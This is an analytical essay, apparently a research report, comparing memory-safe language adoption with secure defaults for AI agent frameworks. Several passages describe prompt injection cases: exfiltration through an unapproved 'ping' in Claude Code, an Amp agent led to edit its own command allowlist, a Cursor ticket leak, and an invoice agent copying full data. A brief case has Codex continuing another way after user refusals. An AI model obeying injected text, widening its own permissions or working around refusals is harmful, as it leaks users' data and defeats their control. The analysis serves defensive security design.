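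In the second group, the model passed all seven extra actions to the user, and people approved 46% of them. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, 37 of 44 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 13 of 44 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. A log of approvals doesn't show whether people considered each request or approved it by reflex.

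The evidence supports Wang and colleagues' account of where intent comes from, but frequent prompts are a poor way to find out what users intend. People seem to engage more with a plan than with a stream of commands, so a framework could prompt users about the plan first, and after that only about actions that depart from it.

### Fewer and clearer questions

A framework can reduce prompts by asking only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, or only before changes that are hard to undo. Salerno and colleagues suggest stating in each prompt whether and how the user can reverse the action.

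A framework can make its protections harder to override for some actions. Auto mode's reviewer, for example, is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Like writing an unsafe block, either choice is a deliberate step, but leaving auto mode also affects every later action.

Refusals also need a clearer meaning. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking and continued in another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A framework could let users choose between "do not run this command" and "do not do anything that needs my password".

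The remaining prompts should explain what an action would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A hidden instruction leads it to copy the full invoices into `report.csv`. When the agent asks to send the file, the recipient and file name both look fine, and only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

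They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, each of whom saw six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
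| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of spelling out the effect is less certain, with an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best prompt, people still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. That prompt also relied on an accurate summary, and in a separate test the system for detecting such problems found 89.2% of 120 violations.

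Code can approve the invoice agent's payments when they match both the vendor database and a purchase order. When the false €9,000 appears, the prompt could read: "Pay Acme €9,000 for invoice A-207? The purchase order says €900. You may not be able to reverse this payment." At 33 seconds per question, the clerk would spend less than two minutes a day on three such questions and nearly two hours on 200.

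## Does the evidence about defaults carry over to agents

Memory-safe languages and safe database interfaces succeeded under five favourable conditions:

1. **Exact definition.** Engineers could state precisely what the flaw was, such as an index past the end of a list.
2. **Mechanical check.** A compiler or library could test for it without knowing what the program was for.
3. **Full coverage.** The protection held for every input, including those an attacker chose.
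4. **Risk in new code.** New code held most of the flaws, so protecting it was enough to bring the total down.
5. **Few exceptions.** Developers seldom used the escape hatch, and other people reviewed it when they did.

Agents can do harm because of ordinary bugs in the framework's code, because they have more authority than the task requires, or because text misleads the model. The conditions hold to a different extent for each of these causes.

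| Condition | Ordinary framework flaws | Excessive authority | Model misdirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact definition | Yes, for many types | Only after someone states the task's limits | No |
| Mechanical check | Yes, for the same types | Yes, for files, sites and accounts | Not reliably |
| Full coverage | Yes, if the safe interface is the only route | Yes, if the limits have no gaps | No |
| Risk in new code | Yes | No, because old permissions persist | No |
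| Few exceptions | Achievable | Not at present | No reliable default exists to make exceptions to |

### Ordinary framework flaws

The comparison is strongest for bugs in the framework itself. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned language-model software and found no new types of coding error. Code injection was the most common type, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from outside data that may carry hidden code), with 22 each. Programmers already know how to define and prevent all three. None of the ten most common types is a memory-safety error, so rewriting these packages in Rust would probably have prevented few of the flaws.

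However, the possible gain is smaller than Android's. Memory-safety flaws once made up 76% of Android's total. Zhang and colleagues analysed 446 OpenClaw advisories, and the common types that stricter defaults or safe abstractions would address account for 140 of them (31%). Some of the rarer types may raise that share, but the largest group, authorization bypass, is harder to prevent by default.

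A framework's developers can keep exceptions to its secure defaults rare in their own code, for example by rejecting any change that runs a raw shell command outside an approved module. They have much less control over the plugins and skills that other people write.

### Excessive authority

A memory-safe language can check an index against the length of the list, but someone has to specify what an agent may do, and the right limits change with the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. By then the agent has read text from outsiders, which could mislead a model that is working out the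 new permissions. Clearing the agent's memory would remove that danger but also erase what it had learned.

Phone apps avoid this difficulty because each has a fixed purpose, and its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent may have no developer who can do this, only a user who describes the task in one line.

Once someone has set a limit, checking it is easy. Wang and colleagues contrast applying a rule that allows reading files in `/project`, which a computer can do instantly, with deciding whether reading the system's list of user accounts is relevant to fixing a bug in a web application. That decision depends on facts the user never wrote down.

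Even a clear limit on an agent can have gaps, and the agent may be able to change the limit itself. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly allowed `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable, without it. An injected instruction could lead the agent to put a password into the address it pinged, and looking up that address sent the password to the attacker. In Amp, another coding agent, the model could edit the settings file that listed which commands needed no approval, so an attacker's text could lead it to add commands to the list. A running Rust program has no comparable way to remove its own index checks.

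Exceptions to the defaults are the weakest point. In one attack on Cursor, a malicious support ticket made the agent leak secrets, but only if the developer had already turned off approval for the ticket system or switched on Auto-Run. The default settings would have helped, but many users of coding agents turn such defaults off. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the usual alternative to constant permission requests was to rely on a model's judgement, which users cannot always control.

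### The dispute over SQL injection

Safe interfaces nearly eliminated SQL injection in the code that used them. Prompt injection looks similar because in both cases the system treats an outsider's data as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, calls this comparison dangerous. Nothing inside a language model gives the guarantee that a prepared statement gives in a database. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. A language model may be the wrong tool for an application that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

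Schneier and Raghavan (2026) similarly conclude in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that companies can block each attack technique once they know about it, but that with today's models they cannot block all undiscovered techniques.

Language models may not always mix instructions and data. Lawrence, in *AI Injection Attacks* (2025), puts memory-safety flaws, cross-site scripting and prompt injection in one family because all three come from systems that store or process code and data together. Processors and browsers later gained ways to keep the two apart, but Lawrence does not know whether anyone can build a language model that does. Schneier and Raghavan also say that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from how companies train them. The claim that models will never separate instructions from data is therefore a guess,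 though a reasonable basis for designing products now.

Another reply is that partial protection can still be valuable. Christodorescu and colleagues note that non-executable memory did not end code-execution attacks, because attackers learned to chain together pieces of code already in the program. Non-executable memory is still a foundation of computer security.

That precedent does not fully carry over, because non-executable memory works every time. Suppose a model resists 99% of malicious instructions and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 100 emails then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attackers can do better by learning from each failure.

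Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave some attacks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a malicious tool whose manual includes "examples" of correct use that contain the attacker's values. A model can copy those values without obeying a hidden command. They also point out that nobody has defined "instruction" precisely enough to separate harmful text from the manuals and linked pages an agent needs to follow.

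David C's objection applies mainly to protections inside the model. The same article credits better defaults with helping to make SQL injection rare, and recommends limiting agents with ordinary code. It cites the rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading an email from Acme, the invoice agent could then do only what Acme could do, so it could not make payments from the company's account. A framework can define and check this rule exactly, and the rule holds however persuasive the email is. The drawback is that the agent can complete fewer tasks, as in Costa and colleagues' banking tests, although labels like those in CaMeL can recover some of them.

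Kern, who developed the case for Safe Coding, co-wrote Google's paper with Díaz and colleagues, but the paper does not promise the same result for agents. It recommends rules outside the model, such as blocking purchases above $500 and asking the user about those between $100 and $500. But when an agent reads a document and then sends an email, it is hard to write a simple rule that distinguishes a summary the user wanted from a leak of the document. The paper therefore also recommends defences based on models, and considers neither kind sufficient alone.

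*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional security assumes engineers can specify acceptable behaviour before release, and that this is impossible for an agent that plans while running. The paper compares an agent to a partly trusted human employee, whose employer limits their authority and prepares to reverse their mistakes. The objection is weaker against limits on access, because a company can keep an agent out of its payroll records without predicting what else the agent will do.

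Case studies also suggest that such limits matter. Christodorescu and colleagues analysed 11 attacks on real agents and judged that all 11 involved a forbidden flow of information and that six also involved a failure of least privilege. They chose the cases as illustrations, so these proportions may not hold for attacks in general.

The SQL comparison is therefore a poor guide to what model training can achieve, but a fairly good guide to designing the tools a model calls, because the checks in those tools work even when an attacker has fooled the model.

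### Permissions and models do not age like code

Android's old code became safer because each flaw sat in particular lines, and fixing those lines removed it. Flaws in an agent framework should become rarer in the same way, but most frameworks are young. If flaws last 2.5 to 4.1 years on average, as in the projects discussed earlier, year-old code still contains 67% to 78% of its original flaws. AI tools that find flaws faster could speed up the decline.

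Permissions do not tend to shrink in a similar way, because an unnecessary permission rarely causes an error that anyone would report. Some permissions expire, but only because a designer chose to make them expire.

A programmer cannot fix a model's susceptibility to misleading text by correcting a line of code. Developers can train a model to resist a known attack, but an attacker can reword it. While a company keeps the same model, the model's resistance stays roughly constant and attackers get better at finding what works, so leaving a deployment unchanged does not make it safer over time.

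Replacing the model changes an agent's risk all at once. A company that hosts a model can therefore improve every product that uses it, including old ones. Android lacked this advantage, because writing new code in Rust did not make the C++ already on people's phones any safer. But a new model can also have new weaknesses, and an agent that switches to a cheaper one may become easier to mislead.

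### How quickly a new default could spread

Rapid growth could partly make up for the lack of decay. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that agent deployments double every year, none retire, and only new ones receive a safer default. The share that predates the change after *t* years is

share(t) = 2^(−t)

After three years, only one deployment in eight is older than the new default. In a codebase that doubles every six years, as in Google's simulation, 71% of the code would still predate the change at that point (2^(−3/6)).

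The old deployments remain, though. Suppose there are 1,000 at the start, each with two incidents a year, and the new default halves that rate.

| After three years | Incidents per year | Incidents per deployment |
|---|---|---|
| No new default | 16,000 | 2.00 |
| New default, which everyone keeps | 9,000 | 1.13 |
| New default, which a quarter of new users switch off | 10,750 | 1.34 |

The new default prevents thousands of incidents a year, but the total still rises from 2,000 to 9,000. Someone who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the default had failed.

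The one-in-eight figure also depends on how products update. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in a new version, which can reach existing users too, but developers who build on a library may keep the old version for years.

### Why agents have no vulnerability rate yet

Android's figures divide flaws by lines of code. That would work for bugs in an agent framework, but not for an agent that deletes a database while all the code works as designed. Researchers could instead count incidents per deployment, task or tool call, but they have not agreed on one measure, and the choice can change the result. If two agents each cause five incidents in 10,000 tasks, but one makes ten times as many tool calls, that agent has one-tenth the incident rate per call even though both have the same rate per task.

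Incidents are also hard to count. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a language model was involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to review 133 software packages by hand. They then read 100 advisories closely and found excessive authority in 20, prompt injection in 18 and both in 10. This overlap suggests that narrower permissions could have limited many of the prompt injection cases. But advisories cover only flaws that someone found and disclosed, and OpenClaw's advisories leave out most prompt injections.

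*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 85 papers and found that 66% dealt with attacks on what a model perceives, such as prompt injection. Only 4.7% dealt with flaws in the actions agents take, such as tool misuse and sandbox escape. A tally of known problems based on these papers would therefore reflect researchers' interests more than the risks companies face.

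The number of vulnerabilities found also depends on how much people search for them. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published that year across all software, as Cornelißen reports in *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. If an agent framework's count doubled over the same period, its code might be no worse than before.

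Counting only the flaws that attackers exploit gives a closer measure of actual harm, but sources still define these flaws differently. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that Google counted 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, lists 674 over eight months. It combines several catalogues and dates each flaw by when one of them first listed it, so its total can include flaws disclosed years earlier.

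The tracker also does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because more organisations can now issue the identifiers that published flaws receive. This raises the number published without making any software less secure.

### A study that could settle the question

A company with many business customers could test a default by randomly assigning those customers to three groups and changing the default for one group at a time. It should assign whole businesses rather than individual users, because colleagues often share settings.

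| Group | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old default | New default | New default | New default |
| B | Old default | Old default | New default | New default |
| C | Old default | Old default | Old default | New default |

Between weeks 7 and 18, some customers have the new default while others still have the old one, so a new model or a wave of attacks would affect both groups. Every customer eventually receives the protection, though they could override it. The analysis should compare customers by the default they received, not the setting they chose. Otherwise, cautious customers who kept the protection would make it look better than it is.

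The company would need to measure at least three outcomes:

- **Incidents:** harmful actions that took effect, per 10,000 tasks
- **Overrides:** how many customers loosened the default, how far and for how long
- **Task completion:** the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finished

Yan also measured how long people spent intervening, which would help show whether a default merely shifts work onto users. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for research into the workarounds that organisations use and the gap between their permission policies and their practice. Interviews with customers who overrode the default could reveal both.

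Reviewers should judge incidents without knowing which default applied, and count blocked attempts separately. A strict default produces a log entry for every refusal, which could make protected agents look more dangerous than unprotected ones.

The study should also measure a type of harm that the default cannot prevent. If the new default restricts network access, it should reduce leaks to unapproved websites but not payments of the wrong amount. If both fall equally, something else, such as a better model, probably caused the improvement. The same kind of comparison made Android's record persuasive.

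Because serious incidents are probably rare, the study would have to be large. If the old default led to two incidents per 10,000 tasks and the new one to one, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 235,000 tasks under each default. In practice it would take more, because tasks from the same company tend to resemble each other. Few universities could run such a study, but a large agent company could. It could also send harmless test attacks to consenting customers, which would provide more data on prompt injection but not on the agent's own mistakes.

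Anthropic came close to this design when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, first for most paid plans and later for every plan. However, customers were not assigned to plans at random, and the change replaced human approval with a model's review rather than making a permissive default stricter. Even so, each plan's weekly rates of incidents, overrides and task completion before and after the switch would be better evidence about agent defaults than any now available.

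## What slowed and sped the adoption of memory-safe languages

Attackers have exploited memory-safety flaws since at least 1988, when the Morris worm spread through the early internet. Java, released in 1995, rules out nearly all of these flaws, yet Android's developers only began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. For most of the intervening years, the available memory-safe languages were poorly suited to low-level software, and companies had a lot of C and C++ code they could not afford to replace. Vendors would also have had to pay for the change themselves, while their customers bore much of the harm from delay.

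### The cost of garbage collection and index checks

A program has to free memory it no longer needs, but if it frees a list too early, it may later read someone else's data. Java, Go and many other memory-safe languages avoid this with garbage collection, in which a built-in component finds and frees memory that nothing refers to any more while the program runs. The search uses processor time and extra memory, and can briefly pause the program.

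A website can usually tolerate such pauses, but a phone's modem has to send and receive data in real time. Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026) gives this as one reason modems still run C and C++. Developers of performance-critical software had few memory-safe languages to choose from until Rust became a realistic choice over the past decade. *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) says they had none, but its own list of memory-safe languages includes SPARK, an older language for high-assurance software that never became a common choice for operating systems or browsers.

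Checking every index takes time too, and C++ traditionally left the checks out for speed. The best measurement of the slowdown comes from Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024). Google made bounds checks in its C++ standard library the default on its servers. The library supplies lists, strings and other data structures. The checks slowed Google's services by 0.30% on average, so a company with 100,000 fully loaded servers would need about 300 more to compensate.

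The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 each year. Crashes caused by invalid memory access fell by 30%. Google had first run the checks in its tests for over a year, then in trial environments, and then on a few services at a time.

*C++26 is done!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that only five Google services opted out of bounds checking entirely, and that programmers bypassed individual checks in seven places. One likely reason is that correct code never fails a bounds check, so the checks rarely interfere with developers' work.

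The low overhead suggests that C++ could have had these checks earlier, although Google partly credits modern compilers, which remove checks they can prove unnecessary. The checks target out-of-bounds errors, which account for only 40% of the memory-safety exploits that Google's researchers recorded in real attacks over a decade. They don't stop a program from using memory it has already freed.

### A billion lines of old code

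Google (2025) estimates that it has around a billion lines of C++, maintained by some 10,000 developers. Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines costs about $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Even if this rough estimate were ten times too high, no company would spend $100 billion to replace software that already works.

People also have to learn the new language. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Rust as somewhat harder to learn than C. Android's experience suggests the benefits take time to appear. Rust's advantage in code review grew considerably between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the team had become better at Rust.

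Tools also take time to mature. In 2025, about six years after the shift began, Vander Stoep described Rust support as mature for Android's system services and libraries. By then, Android's Linux kernel had only just received its first production driver in Rust.

Makers of cars, aircraft and trains face a further delay, because their industries' safety standards also cover the tools that programmers use. Wallach (2026) reports in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that several vendors sell a version of Rust qualified for cars, but that qualification for aircraft, trains and spacecraft was still planned.

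### Who paid and who was harmed

Watson and colleagues suggest that the slow adoption reflects a market failure. A vendor that keeps using C++ saves money immediately, while the damage comes later and falls mostly on other people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a migration would cost a software vendor $5 million and prevent $20 million of damage. If customers would have suffered $18 million of that damage and the vendor $2 million, the vendor loses $3 million by migrating, although society gains $15 million. Liability for defects would change the vendor's calculation, but software companies have rarely faced it.

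Most customers cannot tell which products are memory-safe and have no standard terms for requesting memory safety, which makes it hard for them to pay more for safer products. Watson and colleagues want a technical standard so that buyers can require memory safety in contracts and check that vendors have met the requirement. They also point to the large industry selling security add-ons, which they compare to the kits drivers once bought to correct dangerous flaws in their cars.

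This argument may help explain why Google moved early. Google runs its own C++ on its own servers, so crashes and break-ins there harm the same company that pays to prevent them. A company that sells software for other people to run suffers much less of that harm.

### Safety without a garbage collector

Rust removed the main technical obstacle by moving most of the work from the running program to the compiler. Every piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the data when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but the compiler rejects any program in which a borrower might outlast it:

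```
let list = vec![3, 5, 8];
let first = &list[0];     // borrows an item from the list
drop(list);               // rejected: "first" still needs the list
println!("{}", first);
```

The equivalent mistake in C would compile, and the program might print whatever was now in that memory. Rust's compiler checks for this mistake before the program runs, so the language needs no garbage collector.

Rust programs and C or C++ code can also call each other through unsafe code, so a company can replace one component and leave the rest alone. Google expanded Android's Rust code this way, and the approach suited Android because most of its flaws were in new code. Google also added one Rust component to the Pixel 10's modem, because decades of accumulated code made a full rewrite unattractive.

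Large adopters then began to publish their own results, which gave other companies better evidence than the claims made for the language. Watson and colleagues cite Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Its engineers replaced a proxy based on NGINX, a C program, with one in Rust and reported large gains in speed, efficiency and security. Rust did not prevent all of the company's failures. According to Wallach, in November 2025 one of its programs tried to use a missing value, and the error led to an outage.

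### Faster reviews and fewer rollbacks

Android's developers expected better security from Rust and found that it also made their work faster. Vander Stoep compares changes to Android written in Rust with changes written in C++:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before approval | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | About four times rarer |

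A rollback withdraws a change that causes trouble after approval. It can force other teams to stop and rebuild their work, so avoiding one saves their time as well as the author's.

The comparison has some useful controls. Vander Stoep grouped changes by size, so that small Rust changes were not compared with large C++ ones, and counted only changes by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. Rust's advantage in revisions has also held steady since 2023, which makes it less likely to result from the passing enthusiasm of a few early users.

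But, as with Android's vulnerability figures, nobody assigned developers or tasks to a language at random. Android's Rust code is new, while a C++ change may touch fifteen-year-old code that dozens of other components depend on. Such a change would probably need more review in any language. Comparing Rust with C++ components of the same age, changed by the same people, would remove much of this doubt. Vander Stoep also gives only the ratio of rollback rates, not the rates themselves, and a fall from 4% to 1% of changes would save far more work than a fall from 0.4% to 0.1%.

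Even so, Rust probably accounts for some of the gain, though the data cannot show how much. A fourfold difference is large, and a plausible reason for it is that the compiler catches some mistakes that a C++ reviewer would have to notice. In a 2022 survey, Google's engineers also rated Rust code as easier to review and more likely to be correct.

If the gain is real, a vendor could profit from migrating even if it ignored its customers' losses. In the invented example, a migration that also saved $4 million of developers' time would leave the vendor $1 million better off.

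### Governments ask for roadmaps

Governments began to press for memory-safe languages several years after Android had started to use them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, the UK and New Zealand ask software makers to publish memory-safety roadmaps |
| February 2024 | A White House report calls for wide adoption of memory-safe languages |
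| Autumn 2024 | CISA and the FBI set a date of 1 January 2026 for meeting their memory-safety guidelines |
| June 2025 | CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) publish a guide to the obstacles and ways around them |

CISA (2023) addressed the first guide to executives as well as engineers because executives have to approve the spending. Industrial Cyber's *Global security agencies push for memory safe roadmaps to address software vulnerabilities* lists what a roadmap should contain: phases with dates and outcomes, a date from which new systems will use a memory-safe language, a plan to train developers, and a plan for code from outside the company. CISA warned the industry against putting the problem off for another decade.

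The White House Office of the National Cyber Director published *Back to the Building Blocks*, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as a call for technology companies to adopt memory-safe languages widely. The guidance from CISA and the FBI had a firmer tone and a deadline, but it consisted of recommendations, directed particularly at companies that supply critical infrastructure (Crouse, 2024, *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*). The 2025 guide, which CISA (2025) announced, was more practical and dealt with the difficulties of switching.

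The number of companies that complied is unknown. According to personal notes by tamnd, the best available account, there is no central list of the companies that published a roadmap by January 2026. CISA also runs a voluntary pledge on secure design, but it does not check whether signers have kept their promises. Companies report their own progress when they choose to.

Android's shift began four years before the first of these guides, so government pressure cannot have caused it. The pressure may have persuaded other companies, but without a list of companies that published roadmaps, nobody can compare them with the companies that did not. Its effect on the people who maintain C++ is easier to see.

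### The C++ community's reply

In February 2025 Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, sent the language's standards committee what he called an urgent appeal. In *Note to the C++ standards committee members* (Stroustrup, 2025), he describes C++ as "under attack" from regulators, company managements and promoters of other languages. He cites the US request for memory-safety plans by 2026 and predicts that companies will avoid C++ even where security matters little, because doing so will look like the safe choice.

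Stroustrup objects to the label "C/C++", which lumps modern C++ together with C, and complains that critics ignore the language's strengths. But he considers the demands for memory safety reasonable, and even too weak for the long term. He disagrees about the remedy.

That remedy is a system of safety profiles. A profile is a set of rules that a developer can switch on for a piece of code, and it works in two stages:

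1. The language gains safer building blocks, such as a list that checks every index.
2. The profile forbids the dangerous alternatives, such as reading memory through a raw address with no known length.

Code without a profile behaves as before, so existing programs don't break. Stroustrup warns that without a shared system, each company will impose its own incompatible restrictions.

A rival proposal, Safe C++, would have added Rust-like checks to the language itself. Sean Baxter, who wrote the proposal, said the committee's safety group preferred profiles, according to Techzine. Supporters of profiles consider them easier to adopt because they fit the existing language.

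The weakness of C++ profiles is that they are opt-in. In Finifter and Wagner's study of web frameworks, several teams never turned on protection that was available to them. Profiles also came too late for C++26, the new version of the standard. In January 2026, *Profiles and Safety* (Vandevoorde, Garland and colleagues, 2026) could still cite only an experimental implementation, in one major compiler. A profile to prevent the use of freed memory, one of the most common complaints about C++, needed too much analysis to be among the first. The committee now hopes to include profiles in C++29.

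C++26 does have two other protections. Reading an uninitialized local variable no longer has undefined results, and the standard now includes bounds checks like Google's. Sutter, a former chair of the committee, says that programmers get both protections just by recompiling their code. Vandevoorde and colleagues, however, write that C++ still needs a standard way to request the bounds checks.

The strongest evidence for restricting C++ comes from WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. Its developers applied rules similar to profiles to about 4 million lines of code. In a presentation that Sutter quotes, Apple's Oliver Hunt reported that the current rules would have prevented most past exploits against WebKit. If so, a company with a large C++ program can get much of the benefit without changing languages, although it has to enforce the rules itself.

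C++26 itself is late for a different reason. Several countries voted against it because of contracts, a feature for stating what a function requires and guarantees. Sutter (2026) reports in *C++26 is done (again)!* that the committee revised the text in November and will put it to a second vote.

### Rust in the Linux kernel

In the Linux kernel, the argument over Rust was about who would have to maintain code in a second language. Kernel developers often change the internal functions that drivers rely on, then fix every driver the change breaks. If some of those drivers are in Rust, a developer who knows only C cannot fix them alone.

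The dispute peaked in early 2025, when Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the Linux kernel code that lets devices access memory directly, refused to accept a Rust interface to it. He argued that mixing languages would make the kernel impossible to maintain. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that maintainers did not have to deal with Rust themselves but could not stop others from writing Rust code that used their functions. In December 2025, the kernel's senior developers agreed that Rust was no longer an experiment.

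Linux has not replaced its C. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) groups Linux with Windows, Android and Git as projects that keep their old code and add Rust around it. Torvalds is open to more Rust but says it will not fix logic errors.

### Translating old code with AI

Programs that translate C into Rust have existed for years. One, c2rust, turns a two-line greeting program into a page of unsafe Rust and keeps the original's flaws. Language models can do much better. In Wallach's example, a C program that checks a password reserves eight bytes for what the user types. A longer entry overwrites the variable that records whether the password was right, so an attacker can get in without knowing the password. Google's Gemini translated the program into short, safe Rust without that flaw.

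The example also shows why translations are hard to judge. A perfectly faithful translation would still let the attacker in, so the new program has to behave differently from the old one in some cases and identically in all others. Many old programs lack tests thorough enough to confirm this. Wallach thinks it is harder to produce evidence that two programs are equivalent than to produce the translation.

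Wallach runs TRACTOR, a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that aims to automate the translation of C into Rust of the quality a skilled programmer would write. It began in June 2025 with six teams. Arvinte and Cornelius belong to Intel's, whose tool, IDEAS, works as follows:

1. Ordinary software splits the C program into functions and data structures and puts them in order, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
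2. A language model translates one piece at a time.
3. The Rust compiler rejects any translation that contains unsafe code, and the model tries again.
4. A wrapper connects the new piece to the remaining C, so that the tool can test the half-translated program.

The wrappers that connect Rust to C usually need unsafe code because they exchange raw memory addresses with C. Developers can delete the wrappers once everything is in Rust, but then other C programs can no longer use the library directly.

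TRACTOR's evaluators supplied 80 test projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, chosen because they use features of C that are hard to make safe. A translation counted as correct only if it passed every test for its project.

| Model | Correct without feedback from tests | Correct with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

Some projects had only one test, so a few of the successes may contain undetected errors. Stronger models have come out since and would probably do better.

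The Intel team also translated a command-line program built on libgit2, a library for tracking changes to code, without using its tests. The 112,000 lines of C became 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe code. The result compiled, but several commands crashed. In one place, the program compared two items' addresses instead of their contents, which is memory-safe in Rust but gave the wrong answer every time. Some file functions were missing. A developer working with an AI assistant needed eight hours to get the project's benchmark running and make one important command produce exactly the right output.

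Translating about 4,600 pieces at 55 cents each cost roughly $2,500, or a little over 2 cents a line. At the industry estimate of $1,000 a line, it would have cost $112 million. The gap is so large partly because the team checked only one benchmark and one command, while a company replacing software that its customers rely on would have to check everything. AI can also help with this checking. An agent running Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests for 68 of the C projects, at about $13 per project, that exercised 88% of the possible branches on average.

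Companies have already completed much larger conversions, though neither of the two largest started from C. AI agents moved 535,000 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in 11 days, according to Botmonster Tech. GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agents from TypeScript into about 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. InfoQ (2026) reports in *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* that the work took about 14.5 weeks, with human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. TypeScript is already memory-safe, so the project shows how cheap conversion has become but provides little evidence about security.

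A rewrite can also introduce new flaws. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has switched to Rust versions of basic commands such as `cp` and `rm`, which copy and delete files. Botmonster Tech counts 44 security advisories for the new tools, none of which concerned memory safety.

There therefore needs to be a good reason to replace old code, even when translating it takes almost no effort, especially as its flaws tend to become rarer with age. The best candidates are programs that read files from untrusted sources. Chromium's developers have switched to Rust code for reading PNG images, web fonts and JSON (a common data format). Google has also used AI to translate giflib, a C library for GIF images, into Rust. Its engineers tested the translation with differential fuzzing, which feeds the same generated inputs to the old and new versions and compares the results. According to InfoQ's *Google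 Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the Rust version runs as fast as the original, but people still had to oversee the translation.

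## What would lead agent frameworks to change their defaults

A stricter default immediately brings a framework's maker failed tasks, support requests and lost users, while most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Vendors of C and C++ software faced a similar problem, but agent makers can often change a default in a single release without rewriting the product. OpenClaw and LangChain both did so between late 2025 and mid-2026, with very different results.

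### OpenClaw's five-day default

In March 2026 OpenClaw reduced what a newly installed agent could do by default. According to the release notes, *npm openclaw 2026.3.2*, new local installations would start with a "messaging" set of tools, and users who wanted broad coding and system tools would have to configure them. With these defaults, an invoice agent could answer a supplier but not run the script that extracts amounts.

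CoClaw (2026), an unofficial site about OpenClaw, explained on 6 March that this felt wrong to users because they wanted an agent that edits files, runs commands and finishes the work. A separate guide on CoClaw describes agents that replied normally and remembered the conversation but would not work with files. One user complained on GitHub that the agent had become "chat-only".

The developers soon gave in with a code change, OpenClaw's *fix*, that gave new installations a "coding" set of tools. This restored access to files and commands but not the unrestricted "full" set. According to Verified Skill, the reversal shipped in version 2026.3.7. RealVco's *OpenClaw Release Notes* date the stricter default to 3 March and its reversal to 8 March, so it lasted five days. The hardened configuration that OpenClaw recommends to cautious users still includes the messaging set.

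Other stricter defaults from the same months fared better.

| Stricter default in 2026 | What stopped working | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No scheduled messages to direct chats (February) | Updates sent straight to a person | Reversed soon afterwards |
| Messaging tools only (March) | Reading files and running commands | Reversed after five days |
| Sandbox containers may not join another container's network (February) | An unusual sandbox setup | Still the default in May |
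| No plugin installs if a security scan fails or finds dangerous code (March) | Some harmless plugins | Kept, with fewer false alarms |

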